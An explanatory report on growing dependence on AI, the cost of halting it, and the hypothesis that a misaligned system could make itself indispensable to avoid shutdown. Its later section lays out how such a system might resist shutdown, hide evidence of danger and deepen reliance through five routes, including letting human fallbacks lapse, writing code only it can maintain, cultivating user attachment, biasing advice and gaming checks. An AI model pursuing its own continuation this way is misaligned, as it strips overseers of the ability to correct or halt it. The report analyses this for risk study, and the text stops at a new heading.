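# Rising dependence on AI, the cost of halting it, and systems that make themselves indispensable

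## What it means to halt AI and to depend on it

Dependence on artificial intelligence (AI) means how much a person, a firm or a government would lose if its AI systems stopped working. This matters to AI safety because many plans for dealing with a dangerous system assume that somebody can switch it off, and those plans are of little use if people depend on the system too much to do so. Writers have worried about people becoming dependent on machines since at least 1863.

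A hypothetical hospital uses an ordinary AI system to draft doctors' notes, watch the ward cameras for falls and rank patients waiting in the emergency department. One evening the supplier warns that the ranking may be wrong in ways the staff would not notice, and the managers may have to stop the system that night. If they do, nurses will rank patients by hand, doctors will type their own notes and an extra attendant will walk the wards. These people and any older software that still runs are the hospital's fallback, meaning anything able to take over the system's work.

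The cost of halting, C, is everything the hospital loses by stopping the system. It includes overtime, longer waits, perhaps a tired nurse placing a patient too low in the queue, and the expense of restarting the system. The loss if not halted, L, is the harm done if the fault is real and the system keeps running. Stopping may come too late to prevent that harm, since a bad ranking may already have sent somebody home. The effectiveness of a halt, q, is the probability that stopping prevents the harm, given that the system is dangerous.

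If the managers stop the system, they bear C whether or not the fault is real, but they avoid an expected loss of qL only if it is. The higher C is, the stronger the evidence of a fault must be before stopping is the better choice. If C is at least as large as qL, even certainty that the fault is real would not justify stopping. A system in that position is indispensable in a strict sense. People also use the word more loosely, as doctors may when they call their note-taking software indispensable and mean only that they would hate to lose it.

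Some American hospitals now plan in advance for having to shut off an AI tool. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that technology leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, want a tool's kill switch designed before the tool launches. A kill switch lets a hospital stop the tool, but how much disruption follows depends on the hospital's fallback.

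### One model, one supplier or all frontier AI

"Turning AI off" can mean withdrawing a single model, dropping a supplier, or stopping all frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), and the costs differ enormously. In this report, a removal takes one system or supplier out of use while others stay available, and a halt stops all AI systems of a given kind across a society, temporarily or permanently.

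Removing one model usually costs the least. The supplier can restore the previous version or offer another of its models that runs through the same software and under the same contract. The hospital has to check that the replacement ranks patients sensibly, and may lose some accuracy. Dropping the supplier requires new contracts, new connections to the patient records, more testing and staff retraining. The time and money this takes is called the switching cost. It can be large, but the hospital incurs it only once and then has a working system again.

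If all frontier AI is halted, organizations have no comparable system to switch to. They must fall back on people and older software, which every other organization needs at the same time. A hospital that planned to hire temporary nurses during an outage will compete for them with nearby hospitals that had the same plan. Its insurer, laboratory and drug distributor may also be working by hand, so delays at one will cause delays at the others.

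For this reason, nobody can estimate the cost of a halt by adding up the costs of removals. Suppose that AI saves the hospital $10 million a year compared with working by hand, that three suppliers offer equally good systems, and that switching between them costs $200,000. Leaving each of the three in turn costs only $600,000 in all, because the hospital can always move to another supplier. Losing all three for a year costs at least $10 million, because the hospital has to go back to working by hand.

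The scope of a stop also affects how much good it does. If the fault lies in one model, removing that model may prevent nearly all the harm, so q is close to 1 and C is small. If every supplier's models share the fault, perhaps because the suppliers all train them in the same way, replacing one with another leaves the danger in place. Removing one model is then a poor substitute for halting them all, even though it is less disruptive. Evidence that organizations swap AI products easily is little help in judging whether a country could do without them altogether.

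### Use and dependence

Surveys of AI mostly measure use. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports that adoption among physicians was 81 percent in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey. That figure doesn't show whether those physicians could go back to their old methods, or how quickly.

The invented hospital's system drafts 2,000 notes a day. Without it, each note takes a doctor three minutes longer, so a day's outage adds 100 hours of work for doctors. The hospital can bear this because every doctor there can still write a note. The hospital also has a program that reads brain scans for signs of stroke when no radiologist is on duty. Staff use it about twice a month. If the hospital has ended its contract with the on-call radiologist, losing the program on a night when it is needed could lead to a patient's death. The hospital uses the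 note-writing system thousands of times more often, but it may depend more on the scan reader. Dependence can also grow while use stays flat, as it does here if the program reads no more scans after the radiologist's contract ends than it did before.

*8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) describes health systems dropping tools that patients ignored or that Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, had made redundant. Examples include a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and fall-detection cameras at Renown. A hospital loses almost nothing by halting a tool that patients ignore. Redundant tools are a more ambiguous case, because a hospital that replaces a small tool with a feature of its records software shifts its reliance to a supplier that is probably much harder to leave. These are also tools that their buyers regretted, so they are a poor sample of the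 AI that hospitals value most.

### Why a system might avoid shutdown

A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers train a system on something they can measure, which may differ from what they want. For example, a program trained to shorten the emergency queue might learn to mark waiting patients as seen. If such a program can also plan for what people may do to it, staying in operation is a useful step toward almost any aim, because it will achieve less once somebody switches it off. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that continued operation can become valuable to a system that does not have it as a final goal. They add that this depends on the system and the constraints around it, and that it does not follow that every capable AI must resist intervention. Where the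 reasoning does hold, a system could stay in operation by disabling the off switch, or by making shutdown too disruptive for people to accept.

### The worry from Butler to Joy

Most early writers on machine dependence assumed no such motive. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper on 13 June 1863, the English author Samuel Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that people were breeding much as they breed animals. He argued that usefulness to humans shaped machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. He thought people were already spending their lives tending machines, and he expected machines to become supreme without wanting to. He pictured them as free of ambition, jealousy and greed, and thought they would treat people kindly, as people treat their horses and dogs, because each side needed the other.

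Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once. If anyone called this impossible, he wrote, that proved "the mischief is already done." The letter is partly a joke (it looks forward to a fertile union between two steam engines), but its last argument seriously overreaches by treating the harm a halt would cause as proof of servitude. A city can depend on its water supply without being ruled by it. The harm from halting a system becomes a problem of control when the system may also be dangerous and nothing else can do its work. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people, who may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system.

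Butler returned to the subject at greater length in *Erewhon*, a satirical novel of 1872. In the chapters called "The Book of the Machines," a learned Erewhonian argues that people without any machines, or the knowledge to make them, would die out within weeks. He therefore asks his countrymen to stop all further mechanical progress but destroy only the inventions of the last three hundred years. After much bargaining, they settle on 271 years. Butler had called for a total halt in the letter, but moved to a partial one because people could not survive without machines. The Erewhonian allows that machines might one day become conscious, and he remarks of them that "they serve that they may rule." His explanation doesn't require machines to plan this, because people keep and improve the ones that serve them well and so carry on the struggle for existence on the machines' behalf.

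In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) thought that computers had made Butler's prediction more serious. He rejected the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. Programs that learned checkers could already beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Machines also act faster than people can follow, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." Wiener compared the operator to a patient with sound muscles who can no longer feel where his limbs are. In another example, the owner of a bottle factory set to maximize production goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped the factory six months earlier.

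That owner would gladly have stopped the factory but lacked timely information, whereas Butler's difficulty was the harm that stopping would cause. Wiener came closer to dependence when he compared machines to a clever Greek slave who must often have dominated a duller Roman master. Even there, the trouble came from a conflict between intelligence and obedience. Wiener did not assume hostile intent, and asked only that people take care to give the machine the purpose they really desire.

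The passage closest to the present debate comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign. The Washington Post (1995) printed it under duress. Kaczynski supposed that computer scientists would build machines better than people at everything. People would hand over one decision after another because the machines' decisions brought better results. Eventually, the decisions needed to keep society running would become too complex for humans to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide." He thought people would drift into this dependence, and he expressly denied that the machines would seize power or that people would knowingly give it to them.

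In the terms set out above, Kaczynski was describing an indispensable system. If switching the machines off would kill as many people as the machines could, then C equals L, and since q cannot exceed 1, C is at least qL. This conclusion depends on his treating the machines as a single whole that people must either keep or lose. Elsewhere in the manifesto, he argued that modern technology is so unified that keeping some of it means keeping most of it. He did not discuss replacing one machine with another, or keeping enough trained people to manage without the machines. He also gave no estimate of how fast people would drift into dependence.

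Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) brought the passage to a wide audience. Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw "some merit in the reasoning." He read the passage as a case of unintended consequences, like bacteria growing resistant to overused antibiotics. He himself worried most about robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines that could copy themselves. He proposed relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies, as the United States had given up biological weapons. Relinquishment avoids dependence by acting before anyone relies on the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes a related point with an economic model in which restraint today preserves the option of halting later.

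There are three competing views of how dependence on AI affects the ability to halt it. The first is that ordinary adoption is enough to make every later halt more disruptive and harder to justify, whether or not any system intends this. The second is that a misaligned system would deliberately make people more reliant on it so that nobody dares to switch it off. The third is that the AI systems people depend on remain replaceable, because other suppliers, older software and trained people can take over their work.

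## The view that ordinary adoption makes every later halt harder to justify

A society can become dependent on AI without anybody wanting it to. Firms, governments and individuals hand work to AI because it is cheaper or better, and then stop paying for the people and older software that could take the work back. Each decision adds a little to C, the cost of halting, so a warning that would justify a halt this year may not justify one in a few years.

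Kaczynski predicted a drift of this sort. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds the economics and politics that he left out. The paper uses its title to mean a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government caused by small, continual improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover or a coordinated bid for power by AI systems. The ability to halt AI is part of that influence, and the same pressures affect it.

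### Why firms and governments delegate more

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make faster and better decisions than managers about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. A company that keeps people in charge of those decisions will then move more slowly than its rivals and may lose customers to them. AI is also easier to expand, because an expert takes years to train, while a firm can run another copy of a program for the price of the computing. Employers must also pay social security contributions for their staff and follow rules on wages and safety, and few of these obligations apply to software. Governments have a similar reason to delegate to AI, because a country that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind one that does not.

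*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants, rather than with AI working alone. If those teams are more efficient, they will win the work even when their output expresses values that people working without AI would not have chosen.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) formalizes the claim that this process runs one way. Once an AI agent does a job at a lower risk-adjusted cost than a person, a firm that minimizes its costs has no reason to give the job back. The result assumes that switching costs are negligible, and it holds only while the cost of employing the person and the firm's own constraints stay the same. A rise in the risk from AI could also bring the person back, so the theorem doesn't show that firms would ignore a warning that changed their estimate of that risk.

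### Why the fallback disappears

Delegating work to AI would not by itself make a halt very disruptive if the people who used to do the work were still available. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that decides how much of a task to route through a worker who is worse at it than the AI. Keeping the worker involved lowers output today, but it maintains or builds skill that the firm can use when the AI fails. The more reliable the AI becomes, the less that skill is worth as a fallback. The firm also doesn't capture all of the benefit, because a skilled worker can leave for another employer. But workers prefer jobs that build their skills, so a firm may keep them involved to attract them.

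Suppose the invented hospital's contract with its on-call radiologist costs $300,000 a year, and staff need the scan-reading program 24 times a year. Each time the program fails with no radiologist on call, the hospital loses $500,000 in transfers and legal claims. If the program fails one time in 20, the hospital would expect to lose $600,000 a year without the radiologist, so it keeps the contract. An update then cuts the failure rate to one in 100. The expected loss drops to $120,000, which is less than the radiologist costs, so the hospital ends the contract.

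This decision is sensible if the managers consider only breakdowns. But in a year-long halt, the hospital would be without the program on all 24 occasions, at a cost of $12 million, unless it could find a new radiologist while every other hospital was looking for one too. The hospital has raised its cost of halting by up to $12 million to save $180,000 a year. Keeping the contract would have made financial sense only if the managers put the chance of such a halt above about 1.5 percent a year. Even then, they would have no reason to count the benefit to other hospitals, which would have one less competitor for scarce staff.

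Firms may give up their human fallback before AI can do the job. When people expect AI to take over a task, employers stop training for it and students stop learning it, which makes the takeover more likely. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) adds that cutting junior positions stops the supply of future experts. The paper likens the lost ability to a debt because firms save money immediately, while the shortage of experts appears years later.

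Lost skill can also keep people from giving up AI voluntarily. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population in which people work either unaided or with AI and tend to copy whoever is doing better. The value of unaided work equals the worker's skill, which grows toward 1 with practice and decays toward 0 with reliance on AI. In the simplest version, experts begin to switch only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. With Lambiotte's usual settings, however, a population that has lost its skills returns to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.32. The first people to give up AI earn so little while they relearn that hardly anyone copies them.

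Lambiotte then let people occasionally switch at random and tested the effect of a temporary advantage for AI. The value of AI-assisted work began at 0.6, rose to 1.2 for a while, as it might during a period of low prices, and then returned to 0.6. Every simulated population went back to working mostly unaided when the advantage lasted 15 units of time, but all of them stayed with AI when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is about four months.

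The four-month figure is not a forecast, because Lambiotte did not fit the model to data. The model also describes people who choose freely, whereas a government could order a halt without waiting for them. It would still have to accept lost output while people relearned their skills. That loss grows the longer people have relied on AI, until their skill is gone. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from a related model, in which delegation and declining ability reinforce each other irreversibly past a critical point. In Lambiotte's model, whether a population can return depends on how fast people relearn, so better training might shift the critical point.

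### How dependence spreads between systems and institutions

*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes organizations that tie their software to one platform or their infrastructure to one provider. It argues that AI adds another layer of dependence, because an organization can also tie the way it produces software to particular AI models and tools. If coding agents wrote a hospital's billing program and nobody on the staff understands it, the hospital depends on AI to maintain it, even if the program itself contains no AI. After a halt, the program would work until its first serious fault.

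Connections between systems make a halt more disruptive than the separate outages would be on their own. If a hospital uses one program to rank emergency patients, a second to assign beds from that ranking, and a third to schedule nurses from the bed assignments, stopping the first leaves the other two without usable input. Failures can then prolong each other. In an example from Sienicki and Sienicki, a communications failure hinders the emergency response, which delays repairs and keeps communications down.

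Over a longer period, governments may lose their own reasons to keep people capable. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have educated citizens and extended their political rights partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They compare a future state funded by AI revenue with today's oil states, which rely less on taxing their citizens and so have less need to listen to them. Such a state would have little reason to train people for work that AI already does. It would also lose much of its revenue if AI were halted, just when hospitals and ministries needed money to hire staff.

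Even a policy meant to protect people from AI can add to C. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, a halt also stops that support. More generally, Kulveit and colleagues think that using one institution to correct another shifts the burden onto the first. A state that makes up for people's lost wages also gains power over them.

### Two earlier stories

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several versions of one story. Companies in nearly every industry adopt software that does the work of managers, because companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with each other, until they can operate together without outside input. They sell people many cheap goods, so it is hard to convince a court that they do harm.

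In one version, people eventually become certain that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, but by then the companies' facilities are "so pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs" that nobody can stop them. In another, some citizens ask their governments to shut the companies down earlier. The governments find that this would mean civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them, and no shutdown follows. Critch also varies which jobs the companies automate first and whether banks keep up with them, but the ending stays the same because competition leads to it whichever company takes each step.

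The story combines two obstacles to a halt that are separate terms in the arithmetic. Well-defended facilities make a halt less likely to work, which lowers q, and people's dependence on AI for basic needs makes it more costly, which raises C. By the end of the story, people have all the evidence they could want, but it makes no difference.

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, is more concerned with how slowly the evidence comes in. He expects machine learning to make it far easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as profits or reported crimes, than the goals they really care about. In his scenario, some countries slow their use of AI and fall behind economically and militarily, while people elsewhere do get richer for a while. Well-informed people disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone recognizes that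 something has failed.

### The evidence threshold

The link between cost and evidence takes only a few lines to derive. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous. If people keep it running, their expected loss is pL. If they halt it, they bear C whatever happens, and with probability 1 − q the halt fails to prevent the harm from a dangerous system. Their expected loss is then C + p(1 − q)L. Halting is the better choice when

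pL > C + p(1 − q)L,

which simplifies to

p > C/(qL).

The right-hand side is the evidence threshold, p*. How much evidence is needed to reach it depends on the probability of danger people start with. The Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the system is dangerous, divided by the probability of seeing it if the system is safe. Multiplying the starting odds of danger by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. The table assumes L = 100, q = 0.8 and a starting probability of 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99.

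| Cost of halting (C) | Evidence threshold (p*) | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | about 1.25 |
| 8 | 10% | 11 |
| 40 | 50% | 99 |
| 72 | 90% | 891 |
| 80 | 100% | no evidence suffices |

When the cost of halting the system is 1, a faint suspicion of danger is enough to justify a halt. At 8, people would need something like a test that 88 percent of dangerous systems fail and only 8 percent of safe ones do. At 40, they would also need a second, independent test about as good. At 80, the system is indispensable, and even proof of danger would leave people at best indifferent between halting it and letting it run.

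Evidence that doubles the odds amounts to one bit. While the threshold is small, each doubling of C requires about one more bit. Doubling C from 1 to 2, for example, raises the required Bayes factor from about 1.25 to 2.5. As the threshold rises, each doubling requires more additional evidence. Doubling C from 20 to 40 triples the required factor, from 33 to 99, and after the next doubling no amount of evidence would justify a halt.

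The formula includes losses to everyone, but the people who decide whether to halt a system may weigh those losses differently. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies an engineering method for analyzing accidents to AI, describes managers who recognize that they should take a system offline but are unwilling to do it. Some would lose revenue or disrupt essential services. Others answer to powerful investors or have staked their reputations on the project. A manager's embarrassment is a trivial part of society's C but may be a large part of the manager's own, so managers may wait for more evidence than the formula requires.

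### The race between evidence and cost

Whether growing dependence prevents a halt depends on how fast evidence accumulates compared with how fast C grows. Suppose that the threshold is 1 percent today, that people put the probability of danger at 1 in 800, and that C doubles every year while L and q stay the same. Reaching today's threshold would take about three bits of evidence, and the growth in C adds roughly one more bit each year. If two bits of evidence arrive each year, the gap shrinks by about one bit a year and closes in a little over three years, by which time the threshold has risen to almost 9 percent.

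If only half a bit of evidence arrives each year, it never catches up with the cost. After about six and a half years, C exceeds qL and the system is indispensable, while the probability of danger has risen to about 1.2 percent. To catch up on these figures, evidence has to arrive at about 1.7 bits a year or faster, not just faster than the cost grows, because the last few doublings of C each require much more than one bit. Even at two bits a year, halting is justified for only about three and a half years before the cost becomes too high again.

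These numbers are illustrations. Nobody knows how many bits of evidence about a dangerous AI system arrive in a year, and even the growth of C is hard to measure. The "never" also depends on the doubling continuing until the system is indispensable, and C cannot exceed everything people would lose without AI. If C stopped growing after three years, with the threshold at 8 percent, half a bit of evidence a year would be enough to reach it after about 12 years, provided the harm had not already happened.

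But the evidence may not point toward danger, and a system that behaves well can make a later halt harder on both counts. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers a very powerful AI that would shut itself down if it could get out of its sandbox, the closed environment that confines it. The AI stays confined and helps people with many things, and they become extremely dependent on it, perhaps for their survival. Each year that the AI works well lowers their estimate of p and raises C. Christiano sees a similar difficulty with small accidents. If people deal with them promptly, they may never have the medium-sized accident that would have prompted them to act.

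Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would stand by while all this happened. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out political mobilization, open conflict and people's tendency to resist what others press on them. As a result, he argues, they describe a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and they answer that companies can spend their gains from AI on changing policy and public opinion, which brings them further gains. They also expect legal limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since the more a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it.

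Jedlička is right that rising dependence is not inevitable, but he doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be, and his own list of social forces includes lock-in. Resistance slows the growth of C only where it preserves a fallback. A union does this if it forces a hospital to keep its radiologist, whatever its members think about AI safety, while a protest march has no such effect unless it changes the staffing plan. Governments could also slow adoption on purpose, which Koh and Sanguanmoo examine in an economic model.

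### When dependence changes the harm or the halt

In the race, only C changes, but dependence probably affects L and q as well. The second part of Christiano's essay describes a society that could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack exposes a few systems to conditions unlike those they were trained in, and their failures disrupt others. People can't keep things going without the machines. Christiano supposes that some of these systems seek influence, but a society this fragile would be in trouble whatever caused the first failure.

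The more such a society relies on automation, the more it loses when automation fails, which raises L and lowers the threshold for a halt. If C, the cost of halting, doubles from 8 to 16 while L doubles from 100 to 200, the threshold stays at 10 percent. If L instead triples to 300, the threshold falls to about 6.7 percent, and greater dependence has made a halt easier to justify.

The effect is strongest when the danger is that the system will stop working. People then lose the service whether the system fails or is halted, but halting lets them choose when. Suppose a failure would do 92 units of direct harm and also deprive people of the system for as long as a halt would. L is then 92 + C. If a halt is sure to prevent the direct harm, the threshold is C/(92 + C). At a C of 80 this is about 47 percent, compared with 80 percent if L had stayed at 100, and it never reaches 100 percent however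 large C becomes.

Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, is a different kind of harm, in which people lose their say in an economy that still looks healthy by the usual measures. Because services continue, L does not automatically grow with C, and the system can become indispensable in the strict sense. The argument that dependence blocks a halt is therefore strongest when the harm is a slow loss of influence and weakest when it is a breakdown.

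*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives one monetary estimate of L for a breakdown, based on a scenario in which AI systems cause longer and more frequent blackouts. It assumes that 5 to 15 percent of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months, and calculates a loss of $2.26 trillion. With q at 0.8, a halt that cost $18 billion would be the better choice once the probability of danger passed 1 percent, and a halt that cost $180 billion would need a probability of about 10 percent. In the scenario, countries do remove AI from critical infrastructure, and public services get worse.

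Dependence can also reduce q. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. Copies of a system may be running in other data centers or countries, and people and programs may already have acted on its output. Critch likewise warns that shutting down one company or one AI system may change little if others are ready to take its place. If C doubles from 8 to 16 while q falls from 0.8 to 0.4, with L still at 100, the threshold rises from 10 percent to 40 percent.

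### Extinction and small probabilities

Kulveit and colleagues think that gradual disempowerment could end in human extinction, and Critch's stories end that way. Suppose that a halt costs 100 on a scale where extinction counts as 1,000,000. With q at 0.8, a halt is justified once the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 8,000. Somebody who puts that probability at 1 percent should already favor a halt, and should keep favoring it until C has grown 80-fold, so on this arithmetic dependence hardly matters. The governments in Critch's stories should have accepted even a civil war if they understood that the alternative was extinction, unless they thought that a halt had almost no chance of working.

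The exception is a halt that would kill a large part of humanity, as Kaczynski and Butler's Erewhonian feared. C is then comparable in size to L, so the threshold may be high again.

Officials rarely weigh small probabilities of vast losses in this way. A minister who closed an industry over a 1-in-8,000 chance of extinction would be blamed for the closure and could never prove that it had saved anyone. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which lists the technical measures governments would need for a halt, accepts that governments may not consider halting until there is an emergency. Christiano also doubts that people will respond before a clear warning. Officials who wait for an emergency are likely to weigh C against the damage they can see, which will be closer in size to a blackout than to extinction. Dependence would then strongly affect their decision,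 even if courts and agencies never include C in their standards of proof.

People also disagree about p. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the usual argument from AI systems that resist shutdown to a risk of extinction needs substantial further assumptions and evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that each step in any account of extinction, from the first failure to the loss of any chance of recovery, needs its own support, and that known faults in present systems do not by themselves establish a probability for the whole chain.

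Someone persuaded by these criticisms might put the probability of danger at 1 in 100,000. With the threshold at 1 in 8,000, they would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 12.5 before favoring a halt, and every doubling of C would double the required factor. Even though L is enormous, C is unimportant only to people whose estimate of p is already well above the threshold.

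## The view that a misaligned system would deepen reliance on itself on purpose

Ordinary adoption makes AI systems harder to halt, whatever their aims are. A misaligned system that recognized this could deliberately add to the effect. It could do its work well, accept every new job people offered, and become so useful that nobody dared to stop it. It would not need to disable an off switch or copy itself to another computer.

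The argument has four premises:

1. The system has aims that shutdown would frustrate.
2. It understands that people weigh the cost of shutting it down against the danger of leaving it on.
3. It can raise that cost.
4. Raising the cost is safer for it than open resistance, because the work involved looks like good service.

### Who has made the argument

The premise about shutdown is the most familiar. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) traces it to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, who reasoned from microeconomics that a system pursuing almost any goal would try to become more efficient, protect the goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a similar list that adds better technology and greater cognitive ability. Neither list includes making people dependent, although that could be a means of self-preservation.

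*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022, first released in 2021) briefly raises the possibility that a misaligned system would deepen reliance on itself on purpose. The report examines AI systems that try to gain and keep power in ways their designers did not intend, and its list of some 20 examples of such behavior includes attempts to "increase human reliance on them." Carlsmith does not discuss this item separately when he later goes through the mechanisms one by one, but he does remark that a misaligned system could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services. He also considers cases in which people are unwilling to accept the disruption or danger of correcting a system. His examples are shutting down the internet to eliminate hidden copies and fighting a system that controls powerful weapons; they do not include losing the system's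 services.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that dependence could make shutdown impossible and that AI systems might develop a drive for self-preservation, but it treats these as separate obstacles. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, combines them. In one of its two endings, a misaligned system wins officials' trust through excellent work, and the people who use it come to dread losing access. Neither work calculates how much reliance a system would need to prevent its shutdown.

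### What each premise requires

A system that cares only about finishing the current doctor's note loses nothing if the hospital shuts it down afterward. The premise about aims therefore holds only if the system has aims that extend well beyond the current task and outweigh any that favor accepting shutdown.

A system might also avoid shutdown without reasoning that survival helps it reach a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how training can turn a means into an end. In its example, an agent has to pass through an unpleasant state, where it loses 1 unit, to reach a large but rarely available reward. People approve of the unpleasant state because of where it leads. If the agent learns to value that state even slightly for its own sake, it may stay there forever, losing 1 unit at every step. A system could learn to value staying in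 operation in the same way. *Existential Indifference* (2026) suggests that present models' self-preserving behavior probably comes from imitating the human writing they learned from. This explanation supports the argument less, because a system that merely imitates people might plead for its life in a dramatic scene without ever planning to make itself hard to replace.

The premise about understanding requires more than the situational awareness described in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), in which a system knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. The system would also have to know who can order a shutdown and what they would lose by it. Much of this information is public. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, quotes a legislative clause telling developers to consider, when they carry out a full shutdown,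 whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. A model trained on text that includes this clause has been exposed to the idea that disruption counts against a shutdown.

A system can raise the cost of halting it only if it has time and some influence over how people use it. A program that only transcribes speech has almost no such influence. The same paper argues that once AI is part of power grids, communications and finance, stopping it may be impossible without disrupting civilization. But firms and governments would put AI there for their own reasons, so a misaligned system's deliberate contribution might be a small part of C. That would make the contribution both harder to notice and less important.

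The premise about safety holds only if people cannot easily tell the strategy from ordinary helpfulness. Carlsmith expects misaligned systems to make fewer detectable mistakes as they get better at predicting the consequences of their actions. A system that predicts consequences well would have good reason to choose a method people reward over one they punish.

### Raising the cost, hiding the evidence or resisting the halt

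People should halt a system when the probability that it is dangerous, p, exceeds C/(qL), where C is the cost of halting it, q is the probability that halting works, and L is the loss that halting would prevent. A system could try to avoid being halted by hiding evidence, which keeps people's estimate of p low, or by resisting shutdown, which lowers q. It could also deepen people's reliance on it, which raises C even if the off switch still works.

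With L at 100 and q at 0.8, as before, the system could lift the threshold from 10 percent to 50 percent by raising C from 8 to 40, or by leaving C at 8 and resisting so effectively that q falls to 0.16. It may not need to raise C to qL, because if people put the probability of danger at 5 percent, any C above 4 would deter them for now. But reaching qL would protect the system against whatever people may learn later. The system could also combine the two methods. If it had already cut q to 0.4, it would become indispensable when C reached 40.

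The methods differ mainly in what people learn by watching the system. Suppose that 1 percent of safe systems would interfere with their own shutdown, perhaps because they misunderstood an instruction, compared with 50 percent of dangerous ones. Catching a system doing this multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by 50, which raises an initial estimate of 1 percent to about 34 percent. Now suppose that 90 percent of safe systems and all dangerous ones accept extra work when offered it. Each acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.1. Ten acceptances, even if they counted as independent evidence, would raise the estimate from 1 percent to less than 3 percent, while each new job may have raised C.

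### Five routes and their innocent versions

A system can deepen reliance by taking on more functions. The program that ranks the invented hospital's emergency patients might also offer to assign beds and schedule nurses. A program that wasn't trying to deepen reliance would make the same offer if its developers had trained it to be helpful. In principle, that program should propose the jobs it does best, while one trying to deepen reliance should prefer jobs that a lot of other work depends on, even if it adds little there. In practice these are often the same jobs, because good work is most valuable where other work depends on it.

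A system can let a fallback lapse without doing anything. When managers end the on-call radiologist's contract, a strategic system raises no objection, but neither does an innocent one that nobody has asked about staffing. Managers can learn more by asking the system what they would need to run the ward without it. If its answer is much worse than its answers to equally difficult questions, they have grounds for suspicion, though a single poor answer could be a mistake.

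A system may also produce work that only it can maintain, such as a billing program that no employee understands. Coding agents that aren't trying to deepen reliance will do this too if their developers reward code that works and ignore whether people can read it. The hospital can at least test the code by asking a programmer or a rival model to repair a fault and timing the repair. It can also check whether the system writes clear code only when somebody will review it. That pattern could also arise without intent, because a system rewarded for clarity only during reviews may learn to write clearly only then.

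Personal attachment also raises C, because it makes people unwilling to give the system up even if another could do the same work. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a possible future in which AI systems have a user base, "or even a fanbase," that resists attempts to restrict them, and people might liken switching one off to murder. Carlsmith adds that a system seeking wider use would have an incentive to appeal to ethical concerns about its treatment, whether or not those concerns were justified, though he expects some will be. A companion program might be warm because users like warmth, and it might discourage them from seeing friends because its developer rewards time spent in the app. Its conduct alone would not show whether the motive to keep users was the program's or the company's.

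Finally, a system can advise people to use it more. If a ministry asks its AI system whether to automate another department, the system may recommend doing so because automation is the better choice, or because the supplier has slanted the advice. The ministry can put the same question to a rival system, or describe the product without naming it. If the recommendation changes when the product is named, the ministry has found a bias, but it still doesn't know whether the bias came from the supplier or from the system's own aims.

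Some of these checks are useful, but a capable system might recognize them. Carlsmith argues that if a system with bad aims knows what behavior people are looking for, passing their tests may reveal much less about those aims than they would like. The checks are better at measuring how much people depend on a system than at showing whether it sought that dependence. If only the system can repair the hospital's billing program, replacing the system will be expensive whether or not it intended that.

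### When would a system fight instead?

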